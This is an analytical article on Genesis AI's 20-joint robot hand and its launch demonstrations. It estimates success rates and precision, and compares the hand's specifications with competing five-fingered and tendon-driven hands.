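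Genesis has published no figures for the amount of liquid transferred. Laboratories check a pipette by weighing what it dispenses, since a microliter of water weighs almost exactly a milligram. The video shows that the robot can go through the steps of pipetting, but without such a check, a chemist can't know whether the volumes are accurate.

### Playing the piano

Genesis trained the piano-playing software separately from the main model, using reinforcement learning in simulation, guided by human demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, a simulated robot attempts the task repeatedly, and the software adjusts the robot's behavior to raise its score. Genesis describes the exercise as a stress test of its control system, done partly for fun, so it is not evidence of what GENE-26.5 learned from people at work.

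The piano mainly tests timing. A white key is about 23 mm wide, so a fingertip 15 mm wide can land up to 4 mm to either side of the center without touching the next key. The keys stay in place and can't slip out of the hand. The score fixes every note in advance, so the robot doesn't have to decide anything about the music.

The robot's playing speed is unclear. Notebookcheck gives a rate of about 130 keystrokes per minute, or roughly two per second. A beginner could manage that, and it is hard to reconcile with the "ultra-fast" composition in Genesis AI's press release, especially as one of the two clips is from "Rush E", a piece notorious for its many rapid notes. The figure may be a tempo of 130 beats per minute instead. At four notes per beat, that would be almost nine notes per second, about 115 milliseconds apart.

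The press release also claims that the robot plays at a human level. A digital piano can record the timing and force of every keystroke, so Genesis could easily have supported this claim by publishing the number of wrong notes and the typical timing error. The clips show fast, well-coordinated fingers, but listeners have to judge the accuracy by ear.

### Eggs, straws and tape

A cook cracking an egg with one hand usually strikes it on an edge, then pulls the halves apart with the thumb and index finger on one half and the remaining fingers on the other. The arm makes the strike, while the fingers hold the shell tightly enough to keep it from slipping but not so tightly that it collapses once cracked. The fingers then have to switch from squeezing to pulling without letting go. A hand that can only close its fingers in unison can't do this, so egg cracking is a good test of contact coordination.

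Flipping a drinking straw probably depends on the fingers more than any other task in the videos. The robot handles a straw and its thin plastic cover, both fragile and translucent, then turns the straw around within one hand. A straw is so light that strength hardly matters. The hard parts are repositioning some fingers while others hold the straw, and locating an object that a camera can barely see. Genesis gives no success rate for this task.

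Picking up four objects at once mainly tests how well the hand manages many contacts at once. The robot holds objects of different sizes in one hand, each with a different type of grasp, and sorts them into bins. Releasing them is at least as hard as picking them up, since the fingers have to open around one object while still holding the others. The arm's task is simple by comparison. Genesis presents carrying the objects in one trip instead of four as an efficiency gain over grippers, but publishes no times.

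For wire harnessing, the robot uses both hands to bundle cables, hang them on stands and wrap them in tape. Cables and tape change shape whenever the robot touches them, so it can't rely on a memorized path. The stands hold the cables in place. The arms carry the tape around the bundle, while the fingers keep the tape from folding over or sticking to the wrong surface.

### Cooking with tools

Cooking the meal takes four minutes and involves more than 20 subtasks, an average of less than 12 seconds each. The robot uses a towel, a salt mill, a whisk, a knife, a spatula and a frying pan. With most of these, the fingers must grip steadily while the arm makes the large movements, such as sweeping the spatula through the pan. Cutting the tomato takes more coordination, because one hand turns the tomato while the other cuts.

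The robot presses the knife against the cutting board to change the knife's angle before using it to move the diced tomato. The board makes this easier by supplying a contact that the fingers would otherwise have to provide. This is a sensible technique that people use constantly, but it means this part of the video doesn't show the fingers reorienting a knife by themselves.

Preparing a smoothie is similar in this respect. The robot needs varied grips to handle solid ingredients, soft ones and liquids, and it has to pour carefully, but once the fingers hold a container securely, the wrist controls its angle.

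### The Rubik's Cube and OpenAI's precedent

In the cube task, a separate solver program chose each move and updated its choices as the cube changed. Genesis translated the moves into language instructions, and GENE-26.5 carried them out. The solver, not the model, worked out the solution to the puzzle, though the press release describes the task as requiring "high-speed reasoning".

The physical part is still difficult. One hand has to hold the cube still while the other turns a face, and a face that stops a few degrees short can block the next turn. On a standard cube 57 mm wide, the corner of a face is about 40 mm from its axis, so an error of 5 degrees leaves the corner 3.5 mm out of place. The wrists can supply most of the turning, but the fingers have to grip the right layer, which is 19 mm thick, and adjust their hold as the cube changes orientation.

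Genesis says this is, to its knowledge, the first time a general-purpose two-handed robot has solved a cube. The best-known precedent is from 2019, when OpenAI solved one with a single Shadow Dexterous Hand. OpenAI also used a conventional solver to choose the moves and trained the hand's movements by reinforcement learning in simulation. Using one hand made the task much harder, because the same fingers had to support the cube, turn its faces and often flip it over between turns.

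OpenAI reported that its hand succeeded in 20 percent of attempts at the most difficult scrambles, which took 26 quarter turns, and in 60 percent of attempts at scrambles that took 15. If every turn has the same chance p of success, then

p²⁶ = 0.20, so p = 0.94

For the shorter scrambles, the same calculation gives 97 percent. OpenAI's hand was therefore quite reliable at each turn, including any flip that went with it, but it still failed to solve most of the hardest scrambles. Genesis has not published a success rate for its own cube solving, so its robot may be more reliable than OpenAI's or may just have been lucky on camera.

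### How often the meal would succeed

Genesis told Business Insider that many individual cooking steps succeed 90 to 95 percent of the time, as Notebookcheck reports. One-handed egg cracking and moving the chopped tomato with the knife were the exceptions, succeeding in roughly 50 to 60 percent of attempts during filming, according to eWeek's *Genesis AI’s Eno Robot Tests Whether Enterprise Bots Need Legs* (2026).

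Genesis put the robot's speed at 60 to 70 percent of a person's. At that ratio, a person would finish the four-minute meal in about two and a half minutes. Notebookcheck's introduction mistakenly gives that range as the success rate for difficult tasks, though its main text reports both the speed and the success rate correctly.

A complete meal requires every step to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chances multiply:

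chance of a complete meal = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀

If each of the 20 steps succeeds 95 percent of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. The table also shows the success rate if the two difficult steps succeed 55 percent of the time, and if the robot can notice a failure and retry once with the same odds.

| Assumption | Ordinary steps at 95% | Ordinary steps at 90% |
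|---|---|---|
| All 20 steps ordinary, no retries | 36% | 12% |
| Two steps at 55%, no retries | 12% | 5% |
| Two steps at 55%, one retry on the ordinary steps only | 29% | 25% |
| Two steps at 55%, one retry on every step | 61% | 53% |

A single retry raises a step's success rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)², so 90 percent becomes 99 percent and 55 percent becomes about 80 percent. Recovery therefore matters more to finishing the meal than a few extra points of success at each ordinary step. But the robot first has to notice the failure, and some failures are hard to undo. It can pick up a dropped spatula, or crack a second egg if one is within reach, but getting bits of shell out of the bowl is a new task.

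The independence assumption means that success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, which isn't quite true in a real kitchen. Unevenly chopped tomato, for example, is harder to move with a knife, which would lower the odds. But if failures cluster in bad runs, perhaps because a camera has shifted, the good runs will go better than the multiplication suggests. Even so, without retries the complete meal can't succeed more than about 55 percent of the time, because every successful run needs a cracked egg, and that is the hardest step.

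The calculation also depends on how Genesis counted successes. If it measured each step during full runs, using only runs in which every earlier step had succeeded, multiplying the rates gives the right answer even if the steps aren't independent. If it counted a fumble followed by a recovery as a success, the published rates already include retries, and the last two rows of the table are too optimistic. Genesis has not said whether it did either.

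The number of attempts matters too. If the 55 percent came from 20 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. With 200 attempts, the range would narrow to 48 to 62 percent.

These rates are compatible with the video. Without retries, a robot that completes the meal 12 percent of the time needs about eight attempts on average to produce one good take, and at 5 percent it needs about 20. At four minutes per attempt, a crew could film either number in an afternoon, including cleanup. So the video is good evidence that the robot can cook the meal, but only weak evidence that it would succeed on any given attempt.

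In the press release, Zhou promised robots that could do what only human hands could and "do it reliably, at scale". By the company's own figures, the robot is not reliable, at least with eggs and chopped tomato. Cracking an egg with one hand about half the time is still an impressive research result, and Genesis deserves some credit for disclosing a figure it could have left out.

### How much practice each skill took

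GENE-26.5 performed these tasks after training on examples of them, not "zero-shot". eWeek reports that Genesis trained the robot for at least some of the demonstrations, and Outlook Business reports that the robots need separate training for specific tasks.

Genesis AI gives a figure of under an hour of robot data for most difficult skills, or fewer than 200 recordings for a skill that lasts under 20 seconds. The two figures are consistent, since 200 recordings of 18 seconds total an hour. The company also tests how quickly the model learns tasks absent from its earlier training, with only 20 to 30 minutes of data for each.

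The amount of data recorded for the whole meal is less certain. Notebookcheck reports that the cooking demonstration took several hundred recorded movement sequences. Three hundred sequences would total less than two hours if each covered one short skill, or 20 hours if each covered the full four minutes. Either amount is small compared with the 200,000 hours of mostly human data that the model learned from first.

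Zhou told Business Insider that his team of 60 had trained the robot to play a new piano piece within an hour using both human and robot data, according to Outlook Business. The technical post instead describes reinforcement learning in simulation, guided by human demonstrations. Both accounts can be true if the hour includes the simulated practice, which a fast simulator can run faster than real time, but it's unclear from either account what took an hour.

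The low data requirements are an achievement, because a customer would have to collect this data for every new job, but they don't show how well the skills work in other settings. Genesis calls the kitchen an unsimplified real-world setting but doesn't say whether the robot also cooked in a kitchen that wasn't in its task recordings. A different pan, counter height or brand of egg could lower the success rates, and nobody outside the company knows by how much.

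### What the 2 mm tracking figure measures

Genesis's only published measurements of physical precision are of the arms. The company replaced the arm supplier's control software with its own and compared the two in a pair of tests. When the arm traced a circle 15 cm in diameter in 4 seconds, the average distance between its commanded and actual positions fell from about 20 mm to about 2 mm. When a single joint swung smoothly back and forth, its delay fell from roughly 80 milliseconds to 9, and further tuning reduced it to about 3.

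The two results are consistent. The circle is 47 cm around, so the arm moves at about 12 cm per second. At that speed, a delay of 80 milliseconds puts the arm 9 mm behind its target, and a delay of 9 milliseconds puts it 1 mm behind. If the whole arm has the same delay as the single joint, the delay accounts for about half of the tracking error under either controller. The rest must come from other causes, such as the arm yielding slightly or straying from the path.

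The average tracking error of 2 mm doesn't contradict the pipetting video, even though pipetting requires precision of about a millimeter, because the delay causes less error when the arm slows down. At 1 cm per second, a 9-millisecond delay leaves the arm only 0.1 mm behind, and the model can use its cameras to correct the remaining error.

The hand has its own motors, gears and delays, and its errors add to those of the arm. In the earlier example, a 1-degree knuckle error moves the tip of a straight finger by 1.6 mm. Combined with a 2 mm arm error, the total would be about 2.6 mm if the two were at right angles, or 3.6 mm if they pointed the same way. Better arm software can't remove the fingers' share of the error. The piano clips are the launch's closest thing to a test of finger control, but Genesis published no error figures for them.

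### Eno's demonstrations in June

The best public evidence about Genesis's own hands comes from a Forbes reporter's visit to San Carlos, where the company showed an early prototype of Eno. Humanoid Guide summarizes two demonstrations. In the first, Eno used both hands to bundle wires and wrap them with electrical tape, fumbling but recovering.

The fumble makes the demonstration more convincing. A robot replaying a fixed sequence would probably have continued the taping motions regardless, whereas Eno apparently detected the problem and corrected it. In the table above, this ability raises the chance of a complete meal from 12 to 61 percent. But the reporter saw only one recovery, and estimating a recovery rate would require observing many fumbles.

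In the second demonstration, Eno transferred liquid between its two arms, capped a tube and put it into a centrifuge. The team told Forbes that it had not modified the laboratory equipment. Forbes described the precision as millimeter-level, and Genesis AI claims "millimeter precision" in its announcement of Eno, but neither gives a measurement. Getting the tube into the rotor would show only that the robot was accurate enough for that rotor's opening, which may have left room for error.

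Both demonstrations resemble tasks from the May videos. If Eno's hands are Genesis Hand 1.0 or a close relative, as their specifications suggest, the new design can do at least some of what the demonstration platform did. The summary mentions no egg cracking or straw flipping. Those tasks would have shown more about the fingers, because stands, racks and wrists help less with them.

### Later tests

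Genesis ran many more real-world trials than its videos show. Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026), posted in late May, describes an experiment to test whether the simulator predicts real performance. Genesis tested three versions of the model on 14 tasks, with 200 attempts per task, both on real robots and in simulation. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.90, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.93, so a model that does well in simulation usually does well in reality too.

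The written account of the experiment omits the hand's name and the success rate for every task. But 200 attempts are enough to estimate a success rate to within about 7 percentage points, so Genesis could publish much more precise figures than the ranges it gave to Business Insider. The simulator also includes models of the Wuji Hand, the Sharpa hand, Genesis's own hand and a gripper. Genesis could test them all on the same tasks and report whether its hand does better, though the results would still need confirmation on real hardware.

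No known independent test has measured the hand's accuracy or success rate, and factory use was unlikely to provide such data in the spring of 2026. Koetsier's *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast* quotes Tyler Habowski, a co-founder of the rival hand maker Kyber Labs, as saying that "literally zero robot hands" were doing routine work at the time. Habowski had a commercial interest in making this claim, since his company favors starting with narrow jobs over spectacular demonstrations.

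*Genesis AI* (Colinmaire, 2026) reports that by November 2026, Genesis was testing a few Eno units with customers, including through a partnership with the South Korean company LG CNS. The company had just raised $500 million, and Zhou said part of the money would go toward improving how the robot manipulates objects with its hands (Marchandon and Sterling, 2026, *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation*). The customer trials could provide the first success rates from outside the company's own laboratory, if Genesis or its customers publish them.

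### How to test a fingertip

A repeatability test would provide some of the missing data on precision. The tester sends the hand the same finger position many times and uses a camera system or a laser to measure where the fingertip ends up. The scatter of those positions shows the hand's repeatability, and the distance between the commanded position and the average actual one shows its accuracy. A finger that always stops 3 mm to the left is very repeatable but inaccurate. Software can correct that constant error, but it can't correct random scatter without new information from a camera or touch sensor.

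For industrial robot arms, the international standard ISO 9283 calls for 30 repetitions and defines repeatability as

repeatability = average distance from the mean position + 3 × standard deviation of those distances

If a fingertip lands 0.3 mm from its mean position on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, its repeatability is 0.6 mm. On a straight 90 mm finger, that corresponds to an error of about 0.4 degrees at the knuckle. Flex 2's maker advertises repeatability within 0.2 mm, a third of the 0.6 mm in this example, but the two figures would be comparable only if both tests used the same procedure.

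For a hand, the procedure should include approaches from both directions, because play between the gear teeth shows up when a joint reverses. The tester should also repeat the measurements with a load on the fingertip and after the motors have warmed up. The soft fingertip pad needs separate attention because it can compress by a different amount even when the structure inside it returns to the same place. A pinch test would be even more useful for fine work. In this test, the thumb and index finger close repeatedly on a small force sensor, and the tester records how much the contact point and the force vary.

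The results would help explain the robot's failures. If the fingertips are repeatable to a fraction of a millimeter and the robot still drops half its eggs, the problem is probably in the model, the sensing or the force control. If their positions vary by 3 mm, more training data may not help much. Even excellent results wouldn't show that the robot can pipette, because it also has to find the pipette and plan its movements.

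## How the design compares with other five-fingered hands

Most makers of five-fingered hands publish more figures than Genesis does, but the figures are hard to compare because each maker chooses its own tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) tabulates 33 robotic hands, of which only six have specifications from peer-reviewed papers that state their test methods; for the other 27, buyers have to rely on the manufacturers' claims.

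According to Abuelsamen, "fingertip force" alone covers six measurements. One maker presses a fingertip against a sensor, another pinches the sensor between two fingers, and a third tests how hard someone can pull before the joints give way. Gear friction raises the result of a pulling test without helping the finger press harder, so a stiff hand can seem stronger than it is.

### The specifications side by side

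The table's figures come from the makers where possible, and most of the rest come from the surveys by Pei and Abuelsamen. A dash means no reliable figure was found. The forces for LEAP Hand and the ILDA Hand, a research prototype, come from published tests. The other forces are makers' claims, except the Shadow hand's, which comes second-hand from a comparison in *SyLink Hand* (2026).

| Hand | Driven / total joints | Drive and motor location | Weight | Fingertip force | Speed | Repeatability | Touch sensing | Price or availability |
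|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Hand 1.0 | 20 / not published | "Direct drive", location not published by Genesis | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Wuji Hand | 20 / 20 | Motors in the fingers | Under 600 g (skeleton) | 15 N | — | — | None | About $16,000 |
| Wuji Hand 2 | 20 / 20 | Motors at the joints | 0.6 or 0.9 kg | 12 N | — | — | Fingertip pads (version 2.2) | About $16,000 |
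| ROBOTIS HX5-D20 | 20 / 20 | Motors at the joints | — | — | — | — | — | Announced |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 / 22 | Motors in the hand | 1.3 kg | 20 N | — | — | Array on each finger | About $50,000 |
| AgiBot OmniHand 3 Ultra-M | 20 / — | Motors in the hand | 630 g | — | — | — | Fingertips and palm | — |
| AgiBot OmniHand 2025 | 10 / 16 | — | Up to 510 g | — | 0.5 s to open or close | 0.3 mm | Optional | — |
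| 1X hand for Neo | 25 / 25, with wrist | Tendons, forearm | — | 45 N | — | — | — | Part of Neo |
| Tesla Optimus V3 | 22 / — (estimate) | Tendons, forearm | — | — | — | — | Fingertips | Part of Optimus |
| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 / 24 | Tendons, forearm | 4.3 kg with forearm | About 10 N | — | — | Optional | Over $100,000 |
| Honda multi-fingered hand | 16 / — | — | — | 50 N | 180° per second | — | Touch and force sensors | In development |
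| ILDA Hand | 15 / 20 | Linkages, palm | 1.1 kg | 34 N | — | — | Array | Prototype |
| LEAP Hand (four fingers) | 16 / 16 | Motors at the joints | 595 g | 19.5 N (pulling test) | — | — | None | About $2,000 to build |

Genesis is unusual in publishing neither weight nor fingertip force, since eight of the 12 competitors have a figure for weight and eight have one for fingertip force. It also gives no figures for speed or repeatability, but this is common, as only two competitors have a speed figure and only one has a repeatability figure.

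The two speeds may be the same. The OmniHand closes in half a second, so if its knuckles turn 90 degrees in that time, they average 180 degrees per second, which is Honda's figure.

Robotics Center's *Wuji Dexterous Hand*, a reseller's page, lists a repeatability of ±1 mm and an opening or closing time of 0.3 seconds for the first Wuji Hand. The table omits these figures because resellers contradict one another about this hand, even on whether it uses tendons. If the repeatability figure is right and the demonstration platform used Wuji's hands, the robot's finger positions in the launch videos could have varied by as much as the one-millimeter tolerance for pipetting, and the robot would have relied on its cameras to correct them.

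The table also omits payload. Nine of the hands in Abuelsamen's comparison have a published payload, but no two makers tested it the same way.

### Hands with about 20 motors inside

Genesis's joint count is typical of current high-end hands. Pei finds that leading designs are converging on 20 to 22 driven joints. Wuji, ROBOTIS, AgiBot and Linkerbot each make a hand with 20. BrainCo's Revo 3 has 21, and Sharpa and Unitree each make a hand with 22.

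Of the hands that outsiders have tested, the first Wuji Hand is probably the most similar to the Genesis Hand 1.0. It has four driven joints in each digit. The motors sit inside the finger segments, and the hand is about 201 mm long, according to the reseller MYBOTSHOP. The often-quoted weight of under 600 grams covers only the skeleton. Humanoid.Guide, a directory of robots and their parts, also lists a weight of 0.9 kg.

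Humanoid.Guide describes the Wuji Hand's joints as self-locking. Pushing on a finger can't turn the motor in a self-locking joint, which explains why Zhu and colleagues could not move the joints by hand. Genesis's back-drivable fingers should move when pushed, but they should also draw more current to hold a grip.

Locking doesn't keep the motors cool while the fingers are moving. *Ruka-v2* reports that a Wuji Hand began limiting its power because of heat after about 40 minutes of continuous operation. The designers of another hand ran this test internally, and they don't describe the load. Without a similar test of Genesis's hand, we can't know whether it would last longer.

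Wuji Hand 2 resembles Genesis Hand 1.0 even more closely. It also has 20 driven joints, and Humanoid.Guide's *WUJI HAND 2* describes it as back-drivable, with a soft outer covering. That listing may be unreliable, since it gives two different weights for the same hand. Wuji Technology's *wuji-description*, the company's collection of computer models of its products, adds that version 2.2 has a touch-sensing pad on each fingertip. That version was still in beta in November 2026.

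Wuji states a fingertip force of 12 newtons for the new hand, according to *DexEngine* (2026), compared with about 15 for the old one. Wuji may have reduced the gearing to make the joints back-drivable, which would lower the force, but it may also have changed the motors or the test. *DexEngine* also reports that Wuji's own simulation model produces less force than stated, so the researchers had to raise the model's limits to reach 12 newtons. Only a measurement on a real hand would show whether the model's limits are too low or the advertised figure is too high.

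If Genesis made the same trade-off with similar motors, its fingertips might press with about 10 to 15 newtons of force. This guess is based on one similar hand, but it's about the best available.

Sharpa's Wave has two more driven joints than Genesis's hand, enough in principle to copy all 21 joints of the human digits. Its maker gives a force of 20 newtons, which Pei's survey lists as fingertip force and Abuelsamen's lists as grip force. *Ruka-v2* gives the Wave's price as about $50,000, a figure that comes from third parties.

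The Wave is heavy at 1.3 kg. Sharpa's newer W02 weighs less than 750 grams, a cut of more than 40 percent, and has one joint fewer and touch sensing across the whole hand, according to Pei. Abuelsamen lists Tesollo's DG-5F, which has 20 driven joints and direct drive, at 1,763 grams. That is about three times the weight of the first Wuji Hand's skeleton, which has the same number of joints and is also labeled direct drive. The joint count of Genesis's hand alone therefore doesn't show how heavy it is, but it is probably nearer the light end if it really is the size of a human hand.

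AgiBot's OmniHand 3 Ultra-M, which Pei lists under the brand name AGILINK, has far more touch sensing than Genesis has disclosed. The 630-gram hand has a camera-based touch sensor in each fingertip and more than 300 sensing points in the palm. Such cameras would be harder to fit into Genesis's hand if every finger segment has to match a person's.

ROBOTIS rates its HX5-D20 for a payload of 15 kg, or 20 kg at peak, in *New 5-finger, 20 DOF HX5-D20 hand with ROS 2*. The company also advertises that the hand handles impacts naturally. This is close to Genesis's claim of back-drivability, but neither company gives a number with its claim. Such a number matters because Zhu and colleagues measured wide differences between hands.

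Genesis could therefore best stand out in this group by combining low resistance to being pushed with a useful continuous force. Either one is easy to achieve alone by changing the gear ratio, so Genesis would need to publish both figures for the same hand to show that it had done better than Wuji or Sharpa.

### Tendon hands with motors in the forearm

Companies that build whole humanoids increasingly put the hand motors in the forearm, as Pei notes, while companies that sell hands separately mostly keep them in the palm or fingers so that the hand fits any arm. Genesis builds its own robot, Eno, but if its motors are in the hand, as Notebookcheck reports, it uses the layout typical of companies that sell hands separately. That layout made more sense in May, when Genesis was still using a supplier's arms.

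1X's hand for its household robot Neo has the most joints in the table, but its 25 include the wrist. Genesis's 20 don't appear to, since the wrist of a robot with a self-contained hand is usually part of the arm. If 1X's wrist has two joints, its hand has 23, three more than Genesis's. Those three could be useful, for example in the thumb or palm, but the total doesn't show where they are.

1X also claims a fingertip force of 45 newtons, three times the first Wuji Hand's, but Abuelsamen notes that it gives no test method. 1X's peak torque of 2.6 newton-meters at the base joint gives only about 29 newtons at the tip of the straight 90 mm finger used earlier. To reach 45 newtons, the fingertip has to be closer to the joint:

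2.6 N m / 45 N = 0.058 m, or 58 mm

That is plausible for a bent finger, so both claims can be true. But the same finger could be rated at 29 or 45 newtons depending on its posture, a larger difference than the one between Wuji's two hands. Comparing Genesis's future figure with 1X's would require knowing the finger's posture in each test and whether it can sustain the force.

The tradeoff for this strength is that 1X's cables create friction and need maintenance, and the hand doesn't bolt onto an ordinary arm. Dezeen reported that 1X planned to fit the hands to the first Neo robots it delivered to households, with shipments due in 2026. Those deliveries could give 1X's hand a record of everyday use, which Genesis's hand doesn't yet have.

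Less is certain about Tesla's current Optimus hand. Pei, citing patent analyses, gives it 22 joints, driven by 25 motors in each forearm. Abuelsamen traced a widely repeated figure for the hand to one article's arithmetic and found no statement from Tesla to support it. A patent can also describe a design that the company later changes, so 22 is an estimate.

The patents give more detail about how Tesla may handle the wrist. When a wrist bends, cables running through it get longer or shorter, which can move the fingers even when the hand motors are still. According to Pei, Tesla's routing limits this change when the wrist bends in two directions at once. If Genesis's motors are in the hand, its design avoids the problem because only power and data cables cross the wrist.

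The Shadow Dexterous Hand has as many driven joints as Genesis's hand, plus four that move with other joints. Including its forearm, it weighs 4.3 kg and is 448 mm long, more than twice the length of the Wuji Hand. An arm that can carry 5 kg could lift an object of only 0.7 kg with this hand, compared with 4.4 kg with a 600-gram hand. Shadow asks buyers to discuss pricing, so the six-figure prices in the literature come from other people's comparison tables, as Abuelsamen points out.

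Shadow's great advantage is the amount of published research on its hand. Of the 113 papers on learned manipulation that Abuelsamen surveyed, 21 included experiments with the Shadow hand and none used the hands of 1X or Tesla. A researcher who buys a Shadow hand can therefore compare results with many earlier experiments, including OpenAI's Rubik's Cube work. However well the Genesis hand performs, it does not yet have a comparable body of research.

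### Stronger hands with fewer joints

Honda's hand drives 16 joints instead of 20, and Honda claims a maximum continuous fingertip force of 50 newtons. By the friction rule from the egg example, two rubbery fingertips pressing with 50 newtons each can support 2 × 0.8 × 50 = 80 newtons, the weight of an object of about 8 kg. At the 12 newtons that Wuji states for its second hand, they could hold about 2 kg. A real grip needs a safety margin. The difference in force matters for tools, jar lids and stiff connectors, but very little for eggs.

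Honda also reports how long its hand can sustain a force, which few makers do. The hand can hold 50 newtons for up to 150 seconds, which is long enough to tighten a screw or open a jar, but perhaps not to carry a heavy box across a warehouse. If heat sets the limit, half the force would produce about a quarter of the heat, so the hand could probably hold 25 newtons for much longer. For Genesis Hand 1.0, a force and the time the hand can sustain it would be more useful than a peak force alone.

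Honda's hand has four fewer driven joints, so it loses some freedom to set the angle of each fingertip. But its 16 driven joints are still well above the nine controls that a three-finger grasp needs, and Honda's demonstrations show that the hand can do fine work. Genesis's launch videos cover a wider range of tasks, but they show the demonstration platform. Public evidence doesn't show that the four additional joints in Genesis's own hand make it more dexterous than Honda's.

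Comparing impact-resistance figures can be misleading. Honda's figure is 1.23 meters per second, the speed an object reaches after falling about 8 cm. MYBOTSHOP reports that the Wuji Hand withstands falls from about 80 cm, which end at roughly 4 meters per second. The Wuji Hand isn't necessarily tougher, because Honda may have tested its hand on a moving arm, whose weight would make an impact at the same speed more severe than if the hand fell on its own.

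The evidence for the ILDA Hand, from Korea University, is better because its fingertip force of 34 newtons comes from a peer-reviewed paper. Its 15 motors sit in the palm and move 20 joints through rigid linkages. A designer can therefore get strong fingertips without putting motors in the forearm, but the hand becomes larger and heavier. *SyLink Hand* lists the ILDA Hand at 1.1 kg and 56 mm thick, while Humanoid.Guide lists Wuji Hand 2 at 40 mm thick. A hand the size of a human one has less room for strong motors, and Genesis has to fit in five more than the ILDA Hand has.

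Some hands with fewer joints aren't especially strong. AgiBot's OmniHand 2025 drives 10 of its 16 joints and has a five-finger grip of at least 5 kg, according to AgiBot's *OmniHand Technical Specifications* (2026). Its fingers can't adjust each joint separately, so it should be worse than Genesis's hand at repositioning a pipette or flipping a straw. However, it has a published fingertip repeatability of 0.3 mm, which is useful to a buyer who needs to place parts to within half a millimeter. Genesis's hand could be more or less precise than that.

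Touch sensors add at most 10 grams to the OmniHand 2025. They cover the fingertips, the palm and the back of the hand, and measure forces up to 20 newtons in steps of 0.1 newtons. In the earlier egg example, a soft fingertip needed to press with about 0.4 newtons, or four steps. This is probably enough to detect that the hand is holding the egg, but it leaves little resolution for adjusting the grip. The sensors also measure force in only one direction, so they can't directly detect the egg starting to slide.

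LEAP Hand has only four fingers, so it is an odd fit for this comparison. It costs about $2,000 to build, and anyone can repair it with ordinary parts. In the pulling test, its joints resisted 19.5 newtons, against 8.5 for the far more expensive Allegro Hand. *SyLink Hand* lists its size as about 300 by 100 mm, but that may be unreliable, because the same comparison lists its weight as 350 grams, well below the 595 in Abuelsamen's table. Whatever its exact size, LEAP Hand is clearly larger than a human hand, which is the compromise Genesis wanted to avoid. A laboratory that collects its training data by remote control may not find a good human likeness worth many times the price.

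### Size, covering and glove

Genesis could still have an advantage in the features that make its hand resemble a person's. The company claims an exact human size, a soft covering and a glove that matches the hand, though competitors offer versions of all three.

Sharpa also describes its hand as 1:1 human size, according to Pei. Humanoid.Guide lists Wuji Hand 2 at 180 by 80 by 40 mm, and AgiBot lists the OmniHand 2025 at 180 by 85 by 38.5 mm. Adult hands are typically about 17 to 20 cm long, so both are a normal length. Copying a human pinch also depends on the proportions of the fingers, which these dimensions don't include.

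Genesis may well have matched these details more closely than its competitors, but it has published only a video comparison, so its claim to the best match is currently harder to check than Wuji's geometry. Wuji publishes models of its hands in *wuji-description*, using standard simulator formats that specify where each joint is and how the finger segments connect. Anyone can load them and compare the distances with a person's hand.

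The soft covering is less common but also not unique. Wuji Hand 2 has one, and Wuji's model files include a version of the first hand with a soft pad on the thumb. Pei lists soft fingertips on the hand of Figure 03, a humanoid from the American company Figure. Genesis AI says its covering extends across the palm as well as the fingers, which helps in whole-hand grips, where much of the contact is on the palm. Whether it works better than Wuji's depends on thickness, stiffness, friction and wear, and neither company appears to have published these details.

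Genesis AI's May press release calls the hand and glove a "first-of-its-kind system" (Genesis AI, 2026), which is hard to accept because Wuji was already selling a 20-joint hand and had put its own data glove on sale four months earlier. Wuji Technology says its glove tracks the fingers and has a grid of touch sensors. PaXini, another Chinese company, also pairs its DexH13 hand with a data-collection glove, according to Pei.

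Wuji's glove seems to work on the same principle as Genesis's. Its model includes a transmitter and receiver coils at the fingertips, and one of the file names contains "EMF", the abbreviation Genesis uses for its finger tracking. This supports reading Genesis's "EMF" as electromagnetic tracking. Other commercial gloves use the same method, so the similarity doesn't show that Wuji makes Genesis's glove.

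Wuji's model of the glove has 21 joints per hand and its robot hand has 20, so even this pair doesn't match joint for joint. Genesis has not published how many joints its own glove tracks.

Despite these similarities, there is no good evidence that Genesis Hand 1.0 is a Wuji product under another name. Genesis calls the hand proprietary, and its simulator includes separate models of its own hand and the Wuji Hand. Companies trying to copy the human hand with the same kinds of small motors would likely arrive at similar designs.

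Wuji Hand 2 is the most useful hand to test Genesis Hand 1.0 against because both have 20 driven joints, fingers that should yield to a push, a soft surface and a glove from the same company. If Genesis Hand 1.0 learned new tasks from human recordings with less robot data than Wuji Hand 2, its closer match to the human hand would be the most likely reason. If it didn't, customers could get much the same benefit from Wuji Hand 2, which already sells for about $16,000.

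## Whether a 20-joint hand earns its complexity in working use

Genesis Hand 1.0 and Wuji Hand 2 both compete with the ordinary robot gripper, which has two jaws and usually a single motor. The simpler design costs less, has fewer parts that can break and puts all its strength into one movement. In 2025 and 2026, robots with grippers also learned many tasks that at least one experienced roboticist had thought required fingers, which makes it harder to justify 20 motors in each hand.

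### The case for a human-shaped hand

When Genesis AI unveiled Eno in June 2026, it argued that hands with the form and function of human ones can easily use the tools, objects and environments that people designed for themselves. To use a laboratory pipette, for example, a person holds the barrel with the fingers and presses the plunger with the thumb. An electric drill needs one finger on the trigger while the others hold the handle. A gripper needs its jaws to hold the tool, so the robot has to press the plunger or trigger with its other arm or use a different tool.

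Spare fingers can also save trips by letting a hand carry several objects at once, as the demonstration platform did with four. Suppose a robot needs 4 seconds to pick up and release each object and 6 seconds to travel to the bin and back. Moving four objects one at a time takes 4 × (4 + 6) = 40 seconds, while moving them together takes 16 + 6 = 22 seconds. But if holding several objects doubles the time for each pickup and release, the combined trip takes 32 + 6 = 38 seconds and saves only 2 seconds.

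Genesis also argues that recordings of people at work suit a hand with humanlike fingers. The recordings include skills that a gripper can't reproduce, such as shifting a pen from a writing grip into the palm. How useful this is depends on how much paid work requires such skills.

### What robots with grippers have learned

In September 2025, Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, challenged other roboticists with 15 household tasks, divided into five events with a bronze, a silver and a gold medal each. He chose tasks that the robots of the time seemed badly equipped for. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* explains that those robots generally lacked touch and force feedback, and that their operators could do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them.

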